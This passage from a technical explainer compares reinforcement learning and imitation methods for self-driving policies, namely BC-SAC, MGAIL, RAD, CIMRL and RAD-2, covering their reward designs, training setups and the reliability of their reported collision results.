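where $a'$ is an action the actor would choose in $s'$. Suppose the car is drifting towards a parked van. It has incurred no penalty yet, but it will a moment later, and repeated updates carry that penalty back to the earlier steering. The drift then has a low value before the car gets near the van. The actor, in turn, learns to prefer the actions that the critic values highly.

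"Soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actor's choices are. The bonus keeps the actor trying alternatives instead of settling early on one behavior. SAC also stores past drives and learns from them repeatedly, whereas many other methods need new drives for every update.

Lu and colleagues use a low discount factor, $\gamma = 0.92$. If the policy acts at the recordings' rate of 15 times a second, a penalty one second away keeps 29% of its weight and a penalty three seconds away only 2%. The car can learn from the reward to avoid a van just ahead, but the reward provides little information about which lane to choose for a junction.

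### One objective, two sets of situations

BC-SAC adds an imitation term to the actor's objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first average is over driving by the policy, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy. The second average is over the human recordings $\mathcal{D}$ and grows as the policy gives the human's action a higher probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. The formula is plain SAC when $\lambda = 0$ and approaches behaviour cloning as $\lambda$ grows.

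In the middle of an open lane, where recordings are plentiful, any sensible action gets a safety reward of zero. The critic's estimates therefore barely differ between these actions, and the imitation term largely determines how the car drives.

Once the car has drifted to within half a metre of the kerb, where the recordings are sparse, the imitation term provides almost no target. But the critic's estimates differ sharply between steering towards the kerb and steering away from it, so they can guide the policy without the program having to detect that the situation is unfamiliar. The effects of the two terms aren't fully separate, though, because a single network handles both familiar and unfamiliar situations, and an update for one can change its behaviour in the other.

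In practice, Lu and colleagues alternated between the two terms instead of adding them in each update. They made eight reinforcement updates for every imitation update and gave imitation half the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment. They chose these settings with a grid search. An update's effect also depends on how steeply its objective changes with the network's parameters, so the ratio of updates alone doesn't show how much influence imitation had. In separate trials on a smaller dataset, balancing the two terms gave the fewest failures.

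### A reward for keeping clear

The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{vehicle}}-1,\ 0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. For a car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 0.5 metres inside the road edge, the collision reward is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the off-road reward is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The total for that moment is −1.1.

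Both penalties start when the car is within a metre of a collision or of leaving the road, so the policy can learn from near misses. Lu and colleagues compared this with a reward of −1 for a collision or off-road event and 0 otherwise, and the graded version led to fewer collisions and off-road events. The graded reward is still a crude measure of harm, because any contact with another vehicle scores −1, whether the car brushes a wing mirror or hits an oncoming van head-on.

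The reward also includes nothing for moving, so a car parked on an empty street gets the highest possible score, zero. The policy has to learn to make progress, choose lanes and obey traffic lights from imitation, so Lu and colleagues did not have to design a reward for each.

### Training on the hardest clips

Waymo's recordings, like those behind NAVSIM, are mostly of easy driving. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, reviewed a random sample of these recordings and judged that Waymo's own car was the only thing moving in about half of them. They trained a network to rank ten-second clips by difficulty, using examples from Waymo's routine tests, in which planners under development drive through recorded scenes in simulation. The network learned to predict from the clip alone whether a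 planner would cause a collision or near miss.

They then used the ranking to choose training data for an imitation policy. Training on a random tenth of the clips gave a collision rate of 1.50%, about the same as training on all of them (1.46%). The rate was 1.23% with the hardest tenth and 4.15% with the easiest. But the policy trained on the hardest tenth made less progress, and on easy clips it did no better or slightly worse than the one trained on a random tenth, especially at keeping to the route and the road. Mixing in easier clips and gradually shifting towards hard ones gave the best overall result.

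Lu and colleagues used the same ranking for training and testing. "Hard" in their results therefore means hard for Waymo's earlier planners in simulation, which may not match what a human driver finds difficult.

### Closed-loop imitation as the rival

Unlike behaviour cloning, BC-SAC uses a safety reward and trains in closed loop. Comparing only these two methods can't show which difference helped. Lu and colleagues therefore also compared BC-SAC with model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL), which trains in closed loop without a safety reward.

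MGAIL trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish moments in human drives from moments in the policy's simulated drives. The policy learns to produce drives that the discriminator can't tell from human ones. The "model-based" part comes from *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016). The program can calculate how each action changes the car's later positions, so it can trace a position that looks unlike human driving back to the steering that caused it.

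*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) applied MGAIL to San Francisco traffic. When following the human drivers' routes, the cloned policy collided in 4.60% of clips and the MGAIL policy in 1.20%. Combining the two losses reduced the rate to 0.77%. Closed-loop training can therefore prevent most of a cloned policy's collisions without an added reward.

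### What the combination achieved

Each test clip lasts ten seconds, runs under log replay, and counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at any point. Lu and colleagues put all of a vehicle's recordings from the same day in either the training set or the test set. They trained each method three times with different random seeds. The table shows average failure rates, in percent, after training on the hardest tenth. Route progress is the distance the car covers along the route relative to the human driver, measured on the full test set.

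| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC (reward alone) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The paper's headline result is that BC-SAC has over 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of clips ((4.21 − 2.59) / 4.21). The reduction is 55% against behaviour cloning and 40% against reward alone. MGAIL is the right comparison for the headline because it also practises in closed loop, so beating it requires more than that practice.

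The hardest 1% contains about 1,200 test clips, so the difference between MGAIL and BC-SAC is roughly 20 failures per run. MGAIL's results also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points against 0.31 for BC-SAC. The exact size of BC-SAC's advantage is uncertain, but the advantage is probably real, because BC-SAC had the lowest average failure rate on all three difficulty-ranked sets, whichever data it trained on.

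Choosing hard training clips mattered about as much as adding the reward. MGAIL's failure rate on the hardest 1% of test clips was 4.21% when it trained on the hardest tenth of the dataset and 7.28% when it trained on the full dataset. BC-SAC's rate was 3.72% with the full dataset, so it beat the better version of MGAIL without any selection of clips. The reward seems to have helped most when hard examples were only a small part of the training data.

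### The cost in ordinary driving

On the full test set, MGAIL failed in 2.45% of clips and BC-SAC in 2.81%, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. But when both methods trained on the full dataset, the gap was wider, with MGAIL failing in 2.48% of clips and BC-SAC in 3.35%, so MGAIL may well have been better at everyday driving.

BC-SAC also drove more slowly than MGAIL, covering 87.6% of the human driver's distance compared with 96.6%. This may be because slowing down is often the easiest way to avoid a penalty. SAC alone covered only 71.1%, and its controls jumped between extremes, producing swerves and abrupt acceleration. Adding imitation made the actions much more like a human's but recovered only part of the lost distance. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car cover considerably more distance with little loss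 of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

Slow driving can also cause the rear-end crashes typical of log replay. A human averaging ten metres a second covers 100 metres in a clip, and a policy with BC-SAC's average progress ends up 12 metres behind. If the recording includes a car following ten metres behind the human, that car will hit the policy's car from behind.

### Driving errors or simulation artefacts

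Lu and colleagues examined 80 failures from the hardest 1% and 10% of clips, 40 for each method, and sorted them by type.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object alongside | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Collided after running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Collided after entering the wrong lane or merging badly | 7 | 0 |
| Another road user hit the car after it diverged from the log | 15 | 6 |

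The sample has the same number of failures for each method, so the table shows the mix of failures but not how often each type occurs. Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward directly penalises, make up a much smaller share of failures for BC-SAC. In one example clip that Lu and colleagues published, a pedestrian is getting out of a double-parked car. MGAIL drives too close and causes a collision, while BC-SAC leaves enough room. The seven failures in the wrong lane look like a real weakness, because the reward does not account for lanes.

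The 15 collisions after BC-SAC diverged from the log are harder to judge, because some would not have happened in traffic that could react. Lu and colleagues say these collisions tend not to result directly from the policy's action. If all failures of this type were artefacts of the simulation, BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest 1% would fall to about 1.6% and MGAIL's to about 3.6%, assuming each method has the same share of such failures there as in the sample. BC-SAC's advantage would then grow from 38% to about 55%.

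Some of these crashes may still involve bad driving. Stopping for no reason in a junction is dangerous even if the driver behind has time to react. In one published example, SAC slows in a junction and another car hits it from behind, while BC-SAC keeps its speed and avoids the crash. Lu and colleagues present this as a success for imitation. But SAC's crash is the same kind of event as the divergence collisions. If those are partly artefacts, some of SAC's failures must be too, and the reward-only baseline looks worse than it should.

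Tests by other teams suggest that artefacts are common but don't account for every collision. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, built their own version of BC-SAC and tested it on Waymo's public dataset, also under log replay. They separated collisions the policy caused from ones it couldn't avoid, such as being hit from behind. BC-SAC collided in 2.16% of clips and was at fault in 1.46%, so about a third of its collisions were not its fault. The share was about two thirds for behaviour cloning, which lagged well behind the human drivers.

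Tests with reactive traffic give another estimate of how much log replay raises the collision rate. In the San Francisco tests of MGAIL, Bronstein and colleagues sent the policy through busy scenes along routes the human driver had not taken. Its collision rate was 14.09% under log replay and 7.27% when the eight nearest road users could react. The effect is probably larger than it would be in Lu and colleagues' test, because these routes forced the car away from the log. Reacting drivers can also prevent collisions that the policy's own mistakes would otherwise cause, so not every collision that disappeared was an artefact of log replay.

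Realistic reactions are also hard to simulate. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) finds that when the tested car departs from its recorded path, learned traffic models cause far fewer collisions than log replay but still struggle. Like a cloned policy, they learned from recordings and encounter unfamiliar situations. After BC-SAC, Peng, Luo and colleagues, including Lu and Fu, also used reinforcement learning in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* to reduce collisions among simulated road users.

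### Later comparisons

In V-Max, SAC without imitation collided in 1.74% of clips, slightly better than BC-SAC and the opposite of Waymo's result. The difference may mean little, because Charraut and colleagues spent most of their tuning effort on SAC and reported only the best of three runs for each method. But their SAC reward also included progress along the route and a penalty for running red lights. Imitation may have helped in Waymo's experiment partly because it supplied what a safety-only reward left out.

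*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the eight-to-one mixture with a different reinforcement learning algorithm on nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded driving in four cities. Every method used the same small network. With reactive traffic, behaviour cloning scored 32 out of 100 and the mixture scored 78. The mixture scored almost the same under log replay (77), which suggests that it had not learned to rely on traffic following the log.

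A third method scored even higher, at 87. It builds the demonstrations into the reward, which is higher at each moment of a simulated drive the closer the car is to the human's position and speed at that moment. A drive ends with a penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's speed. The demonstration therefore keeps guiding the car after it has drifted, which BC-SAC's imitation term can hardly do. Removing the rule that ends a drive at a collision lowered the score to 79, so the gain relied partly on an explicit safety signal.

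The cloning score of 32 understates what imitation can do. Flow Planner, a much larger imitation policy, scored 83 on the same test, which also beat the mixture. As with the CARLA policies that copied a better-designed expert, careful imitation can achieve much of the improvement that would be credited to the reward in a comparison with a weak baseline.

### Other cities and camera images

Lu and colleagues tested BC-SAC only on clips from San Francisco, so the results show how it handles new situations in a city it was trained on. The hardest 1% of clips contain rare situations, but the kinds of street, the signals and the local driving habits are the same as in the training data.

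V-Max gives some idea of what might happen. Charraut and colleagues trained SAC, without imitation, on Waymo's public recordings from San Francisco and Phoenix and then tested it on nuPlan. The share of clips it completed without a collision, leaving the road or running a red light fell from 97.3% to 87.7%. The collision rate hardly changed, at 1.8% and 1.9%. Subtracting the collision and off-road rates from the total implies that most of the new failures were red-light violations. Training on both datasets raised the nuPlan result to 95.4%. Closed-loop training had taught the policy to avoid other cars in both datasets, but it needed examples from nuPlan to deal with the traffic lights there.

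The Waymo test also leaves out interpreting camera images. The policy received objects that the recording car had detected from its own position. When BC-SAC steered somewhere else, the simulator did not produce new images from there, so the policy never had to recognise a pedestrian from an unfamiliar angle or deal with a van that blocked its view from its new position.

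## Training from cameras in reconstructed streets: RAD

Unlike BC-SAC, a policy that drives from camera images needs new images whenever it leaves the recorded path, and the recording doesn't contain them. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, from which a program can render the missing views. CARLA can also render a view from any position, but it is built on a game engine, and its images don't look like real streets. The researchers behind *RAD* work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips and software for assisted driving. Their policy is end-to-end, meaning that it takes images from several cameras and chooses the steering and speed.

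### Rebuilding a street from its recording

RAD builds its scenes with a technique that Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. The technique starts from photographs of a scene and the camera's position for each one. The software that works out these positions also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. Each point becomes a Gaussian, a soft-edged ellipsoid with its own position, shape, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle.

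To render an image, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends the ones that cover each pixel:

$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th Gaussian, counting from the camera, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest Gaussian has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and the second supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%. The last 20% comes from whatever lies behind them.

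The program renders the scene from the position of a real photograph, compares the two images and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It also adds Gaussians where detail is missing and removes some that contribute little. The finished scenes in Kerbl and colleagues' tests had one to five million Gaussians, and a graphics processor could render at least 30 high-definition images of them a second. Reinforcement learning needs this speed because every decision the policy makes requires a new set of camera images.

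The original technique assumes that nothing in the scene moves. Later versions for driving build a street from separate components, so vehicles can move through it.

The photographs constrain the Gaussians only from the positions where the camera took them. Kerbl and colleagues found smeared and blotchy areas in parts of a scene that the photographs covered poorly, and in views that overlapped little with the photographs. Reconstructions from driving recordings are especially prone to this because the car usually drives along a street once, in one lane. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *RGE-GS* that a single pass often scans the road incompletely, and *ReconDreamer* reports that reconstructed driving scenes render poorly during lane changes that the recording car did not make.

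### Three stages of training

Gao and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of driving by human experts and automatically labelled the lanes, signals and other road users. In the first stage, the network learns perception from these labels. It converts the camera images into a map of features seen from above, and learns to use that map to mark lane lines and road edges and to predict where other road users will go.

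In the second stage, the policy learns to imitate the human drivers. The perception layers are now frozen, so training changes only the planner and a separate image encoder, which gives the planner details that the lane and object layers may have missed. Gao and colleagues separated perception from planning to keep the two objectives from interfering with each other. KE:SAI's later recipe separates them in a similar way, but for a different reason.

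The third stage adds the reward. From the 2,000 hours, Gao and colleagues selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and reconstructed each as its own scene. They used 3,968 for training and kept 337 for testing. Thirty-two copies of the policy drive in parallel, each in a randomly chosen training scene under log replay. Training alternates between reinforcement steps on these simulated drives and imitation steps on the human recordings. The perception layers stay frozen, while the planner and the separate image encoder continue to learn.

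### Separate choices for steering and speed

At each decision, the policy chooses how far the car should move over the next half second. It has 61 options for sideways movement, from 0.75 metres left to 0.75 metres right in steps of 2.5 centimetres, and 61 for forward movement, from 0 to 15 metres in steps of 25 centimetres. The top speed is therefore 108 km/h.

VADv2, an earlier policy from the same group, chose among 4,096 complete paths, each three seconds long. Gao and colleagues explain in their conference slides for *RAD* that so many options made it hard for reinforcement learning to explore and settle on a good policy. RAD's two lists of 61 options, one for steering and one for speed, still allow 3,721 combinations, but the policy has to learn only 122 probabilities, and each drive provides separate evidence about steering and speed.

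Because the policy draws steering and speed independently, it can mix parts of two incompatible plans. Suppose it can either pass a stopped van on the left at normal speed or stay behind it and brake. If it gives both plans a fair probability, it may draw the steering from one and the speed from the other. The next decision can correct the mismatch if the van is far enough away.

### Four penalties

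The car receives a penalty for hitting a moving road user, hitting a static obstacle, straying more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human's direction. Any of these also ends the drive, because the rendered images usually become too poor to learn from afterwards.

The program measures the distance to the nearest point on the human's path, so the car can fall far behind the human without a penalty. As in BC-SAC, the reward does not encourage progress, so the policy has to learn it from the demonstrations.

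The training program applies the penalty for hitting a moving road user only to the speed choice, and the other three penalties only to steering. This makes it clearer which choice to correct, but it also limits what the policy can learn from the reward. If the car hits a bollard, the program uses the penalty to correct the steering but not the speed. If a van pulls out and the car hits it, the policy learns from the penalty to slow down sooner, but not to steer around the van.

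### Proximal policy optimisation

A collision usually results from several earlier decisions, and the training program has to work out how much each contributed. RAD uses a value network $V(s)$, which predicts the total discounted reward from situation $s$ onwards. The program compares this prediction with what happened next:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

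The term $\delta_t$ is positive if a step went better than predicted and negative if it went worse. The advantage $\hat A_t$ adds up these terms from decision $t$ onwards, giving later ones less weight. RAD sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a crash ten decisions later gets about 21% of the weight of a crash at decision $t$.

The policy then has to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If it changes too much at once, it may end up in situations that the recent drives say nothing about. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the incentive for large changes. It maximises

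$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that did the driving. RAD sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for steering.

Suppose the old policy gave gentle braking a probability of 0.10, and braking turned out well, with an advantage of 2. Raising that probability increases the objective only up to a probability of 0.12, where $\rho_t = 1.2$, because the clipped term stays at 2.4 beyond that point. If braking had turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, lowering the probability would increase the objective only down to 0.08.

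Taking the minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of this bad action has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. PPO uses the unclipped term because it is lower. That term still falls as the probability rises, so the objective keeps pushing the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping or any other limit, it averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

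### Shifting probability towards the brake

PPO learns only from the action the car took. Suppose the policy chose to cover 5 metres in the next half second and the car hit the back of a van. PPO makes that option less likely and the other 60 options more likely, including the faster ones. The policy might need many more crashes to learn that only the slower ones help.

Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary term. It uses two totals: the probability of all options slower than the one the car took, and the probability of all faster ones. If the collision was ahead, training raises the slower total relative to the faster one. With invented numbers, the slower options might go from 30% to 45% while the faster ones fall from 60% to 45%. If the collision came from behind, training favours the faster options instead. Three similar terms steer the car away from static obstacles, back towards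 the human's path and back to the human's direction.

RAD therefore learns only partly by trial and error. The simulation detects crashes, but engineers wrote the rule that the car should brake to avoid a collision ahead.

### Mixing reward and imitation

Gao and colleagues varied the number of reinforcement steps per imitation step in the third stage to find the best mixture. All the policies had already learned from the human drivers in the second stage, so "reward only" means no further imitation in the third.

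The collision ratio is the share of test scenes in which the car hits something. The deviation ratio is the share in which it exceeds the 2-metre or 40-degree limit. The next column gives the average distance from the human's path before any such failure. Jerk measures how abruptly the car's acceleration changes, so lower values mean a smoother ride.

| Reward steps : imitation steps | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio | Distance from human path (m) | Forward jerk | Sideways jerk |
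|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 (imitation only) | 0.229 | 0.066 | 0.238 | 3.93 | 0.103 |
| 1:0 (reward only) | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.345 | 4.20 | 0.085 |
| 2:1 | 0.137 | 0.059 | 0.274 | 4.54 | 0.092 |
| 4:1 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.257 | 4.50 | 0.082 |
| 8:1 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.323 | 5.29 | 0.115 |

Training by imitation alone kept the car closest to the human's path but led to the most collisions. Training on reward alone reduced collisions by more than a third, but the car strayed about 11 centimetres further from the path. With four parts reinforcement learning to one part imitation, the policy had the fewest collisions and stayed almost as close to the path as the imitation-only policy. Its sideways movement was smoother, but its acceleration and braking were somewhat more abrupt.

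With 337 test scenes, the collision ratios correspond to collisions in 77 scenes for imitation only, 48 for reward only, 30 at four to one and 42 at eight to one. The drop from 77 to 30 is too large to be chance in the choice of scenes. The 12-scene difference between four to one and eight to one could easily be chance, and each row comes from a single reported result. The jerk figures also suggest some randomness, since eight to one gave a rougher ride than four to one or reward alone. Codevilla and colleagues found in 2019 that the random seed alone could change a policy's success rate by tens of points. Gao and colleagues also used the test scenes to pick the ratio, so the 0.089 collision ratio at four to one is slightly optimistic.

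The results for the auxiliary terms are more surprising.

| Third-stage objective | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and all four auxiliary terms | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| Without the braking and accelerating term | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| Auxiliary terms without PPO | 0.187 | 0.077 |
| PPO without auxiliary terms | 0.249 | 0.077 |

PPO without the auxiliary terms made the policy no safer than imitation alone (0.249 against 0.229), even with a collision penalty and thousands of realistic scenes. The auxiliary terms, which encode engineers' rules, helped somewhat on their own, but the large gain came from combining them with PPO. Presumably a longer run of PPO would eventually have made the policy safer without these terms, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

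Each of the four penalties also contributed. Without the penalty for hitting moving road users, the collision ratio was 0.238, about the same as for imitation. With that penalty alone, it was 0.172, nearly twice the ratio with all four. Penalising departures from the human's path therefore also reduced collisions. One likely reason is that under log replay, other road users repeat the movements they made around the human driver, so the car is safest close to the human's path.

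### Three times lower, or 2.6

*RAD* claims in its abstract a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. Gao and colleagues compared it with three such systems, which they trained on the same amount of human driving and tested in the same 337 scenes. RAD had a collision ratio of 0.089, about a third of VADv2's 0.270, while VAD had 0.335 and GenAD 0.341. However, the systems also differ in network design and in how they represent actions.

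The improvement over the same network trained only by imitation is 2.6-fold (0.229 / 0.089), which is the better estimate of what the third stage added.

RAD had a smaller advantage over other systems in a later test. *Senna-2* (2026) introduced another benchmark of reconstructed high-risk scenes, with 1,044 for training and 256 for testing. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to RAD, reports collision ratios on this benchmark of 0.281 for RAD, 0.422 for VADv2 and 0.502 for VAD. RAD's ratio was two thirds of VADv2's, compared with one third in the original test, so the size of its advantage evidently depends on the test. The new benchmark may be harder, and its training set is about a quarter the size of the original one.

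The imitation-only policy may also have been at a disadvantage because it learned entirely from real camera images but was tested on rendered ones. RAD had practised on thousands of rendered scenes, so some of its gain could come from getting used to their flaws. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the policy trained with PPO without auxiliary terms had practised on the same scenes and still collided in a quarter of the tests.

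Slower driving is harder to rule out. BC-SAC gained some of its safety by travelling less far than the human driver, and none of the nine measures for RAD tracks progress. Very slow driving would cause rear-end crashes under log replay, but a modest loss of speed would not show up in the results.

### Which unfamiliar situations the training reaches

The drifting car in the first section would still have been well within RAD's 2-metre limit after three seconds. When RAD's policy drifts like this, it sees images rendered from the new position and receives a penalty if it fails to recover. The policy therefore practises handling the covariate shift that demonstrations leave out, and unlike BC-SAC, it does so with camera images. It can also practise being late or early, because views from elsewhere along the human's path are still close to recorded ones.

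RAD ends a practice run when the car strays more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or turns more than 40 degrees from the human's heading. Two metres is less than the width of a typical lane. If the human stayed in lane behind a braking lorry, the policy can learn to brake harder or shift slightly, but moving into an empty lane alongside counts as a failure. The policy also gets no practice at recovering from the wrong lane or from a larger spin.

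Better rendering could widen the limit. *ReconDreamer-RL* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the poor quality of views from new paths as a main weakness of training in reconstructed scenes. One remedy, which *ReconDreamer#* (2026) describes and builds on, uses a half-trained reconstruction to render blurred images along the recorded route, then trains a second network to repair them using the matching real images. That network then repairs views from new paths, which become extra training data for the reconstruction. But the network fills in parts of the scene that no camera saw, so a repaired image may look convincing and still be wrong.

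RAD's policy also gets no practice with drivers who respond to it, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. At a merge, the recorded drivers leave a gap where and when the human joined. If the policy arrives a second later, the gap may have closed, and no driver will open another. Log replay may even teach a bad habit, because the auxiliary term makes acceleration more likely when a recorded car hits the policy's car from behind. A real driver behind it would usually have braked. In the *Senna-2* scenes, RAD was at fault in about 40% of its collisions, and these at-fault collisions occurred in 11.3% of clips.

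Reinforcement learning can't repair the policy's frozen perception layers either. If they miss a cyclist at an unusual angle, the penalty for the crash can change the separate image encoder and how the planner reacts to its inputs, but the object detector will miss the next cyclist too. Freezing does keep these layers from adapting to flaws in the rendering, though the image encoder still can. For example, it might learn that a blurred kerb means the car has strayed, a cue that doesn't exist on a real road. The imitation steps, which use real images, should limit this. Pedestrians are a particular concern because their bodies change shape as they walk. Gao and colleagues list them, along with low light, among the things that their scenes render poorly.

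The reconstructions also can't produce a new city or a snowfall, because each scene reproduces one recorded street in the light and weather of that day. The test doesn't measure how well the policy generalizes to new cities or weather, because Gao and colleagues held out clips from the same collection rather than whole cities or types of weather. The 337 test scenes do measure whether the policy can handle risky traffic it hasn't met before. They were chosen for their danger, so the collision ratio of 0.089 doesn't estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary driving.

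## Letting rewards choose among imitated plans: CIMRL and RAD-2

RAD uses its reward to change the network that learned from human drivers. Choosing among several imitated plans is a much smaller problem for reinforcement learning, and each plan already resembles something a human did.

### Switching between two imitated drivers

An early version of this approach dealt with near-accidents, where a small difference in the situation can call for a completely different action. A car turning left across traffic can go if the oncoming car is slow enough, but must wait if that car is slightly faster. Neural networks handle such sharp changes badly because they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) therefore cloned an aggressive driver and a timid one separately,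 then used PPO to train another network that decides which of the two drives for the next few time steps. The reward contains only a small penalty for elapsed time and a very large one for a collision. It needs no term for smoothness because the cloned drivers already drive smoothly.

The five test situations included a car ahead that stops abruptly and an oncoming car hidden behind a truck. In CARLA, the switching policy collided less often and finished sooner than a policy cloned from both drivers' demonstrations together. It was about as safe as the timid driver, and faster. The cloned policy was mildly aggressive in some runs and mildly timid in others, but it never learned when each style was appropriate. When 49 people rated drives from a merging scene, they preferred the switching policy.

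The paper also proves that the best possible switching policy scores at least as well as either driver alone, since it could pick the same driver every time. The proof doesn't show that training will find that policy, and switching at random can do worse than either driver. Switching also can't help when neither driver makes the needed maneuver, for example when the only way to avoid a crash is to swerve onto the shoulder and neither driver ever swerves.

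### CIMRL: choosing under a risk limit

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues at Nuro, a US self-driving company, 2024) replaces the two drivers with a list of paths that changes with the scene. A network trained by imitation proposes the paths, and a form of soft actor-critic learns to choose among them.

CIMRL has two critics. $Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)$ estimates the future reward, mainly for progress, if the car takes path $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ estimates the future harm. Leaving out the randomness used in training, the rule for choosing is

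$$a^*=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a:\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\epsilon}\ Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) & \text{if any path has } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\epsilon\\[4pt] \arg\min_{a}\ Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the risk limit $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the car is behind a cyclist. Overtaking now has a task value of 8 and a risk of 0.4, following has 5 and 0.1, and stopping has 1 and 0.05. Overtaking exceeds the limit, and following has a higher task value than stopping, so the car follows. If a child then runs into the road and the risks rise to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, no path meets the limit, so the car stops because that has the lowest risk.

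Near the limit, a tiny change in estimated risk could make the car switch abruptly between plans. CIMRL therefore divides the task value by a number that grows with the risk, so a dangerous path loses value before the limit excludes it. Collisions are rare, and one-step updates would take a long time to carry a collision's penalty back to the choices that caused it, so the training program works backwards from the end of each drive.

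Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL on Waymo's public recordings in the Waymax simulator. The imitation baseline always follows the path to which its network assigns the highest probability.

| Method | Collisions (%) | Off-road events (%) | Average distance from the human's position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.29 | 14.22 | 29.93 |
| SAC without imitated paths | 18.03 | 24.73 | 0.58 |
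| CIMRL | 16.76 | 21.65 | 1.62 |

CIMRL had less than half as many collisions as imitation, but it left the road about 50% more often. SAC had almost as few collisions without any imitated paths and stayed closer to the human's driving, so this test is weak evidence that the imitated paths helped. All three methods also had very high collision rates. By comparison, Charraut and colleagues' version of BC-SAC collided in 2.16% of clips from the same public dataset, although their setup differed.

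Booher and colleagues put much of the blame on the network that proposes the paths. It places its goal points relative to the car's heading, so once the heading has drifted, the goals can land off the road and leave no good path to choose. This is covariate shift in the proposals themselves, which get worse in the situations where a good path matters most.

A further test used 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data. The paper presents the results as real-world performance, but they come from simulation in which other road users don't react. The figures are apparently scaled so that behaviour cloning scores 100. Choosing among cloned paths reduced collisions to 82 and stuck cases to 55. Adding paths from hand-written rules reduced stuck cases to 17 but raised collisions to 88. Many of the stuck cars had evidently lacked a path that would get them moving again. Nuro also ran CIMRL policies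 on public roads, but Booher and colleagues give no figures for that driving.

### RAD-2: training the generator as well

CIMRL keeps the network that proposes plans fixed and leaves refining it to future work. RAD-2, which the group behind RAD released in April 2026, trains both a generator that proposes 32 paths and a discriminator that scores them. The discriminator learns from what happened after the car followed the paths the discriminator chose, whereas MGAIL's learns to tell human drives from simulated ones.

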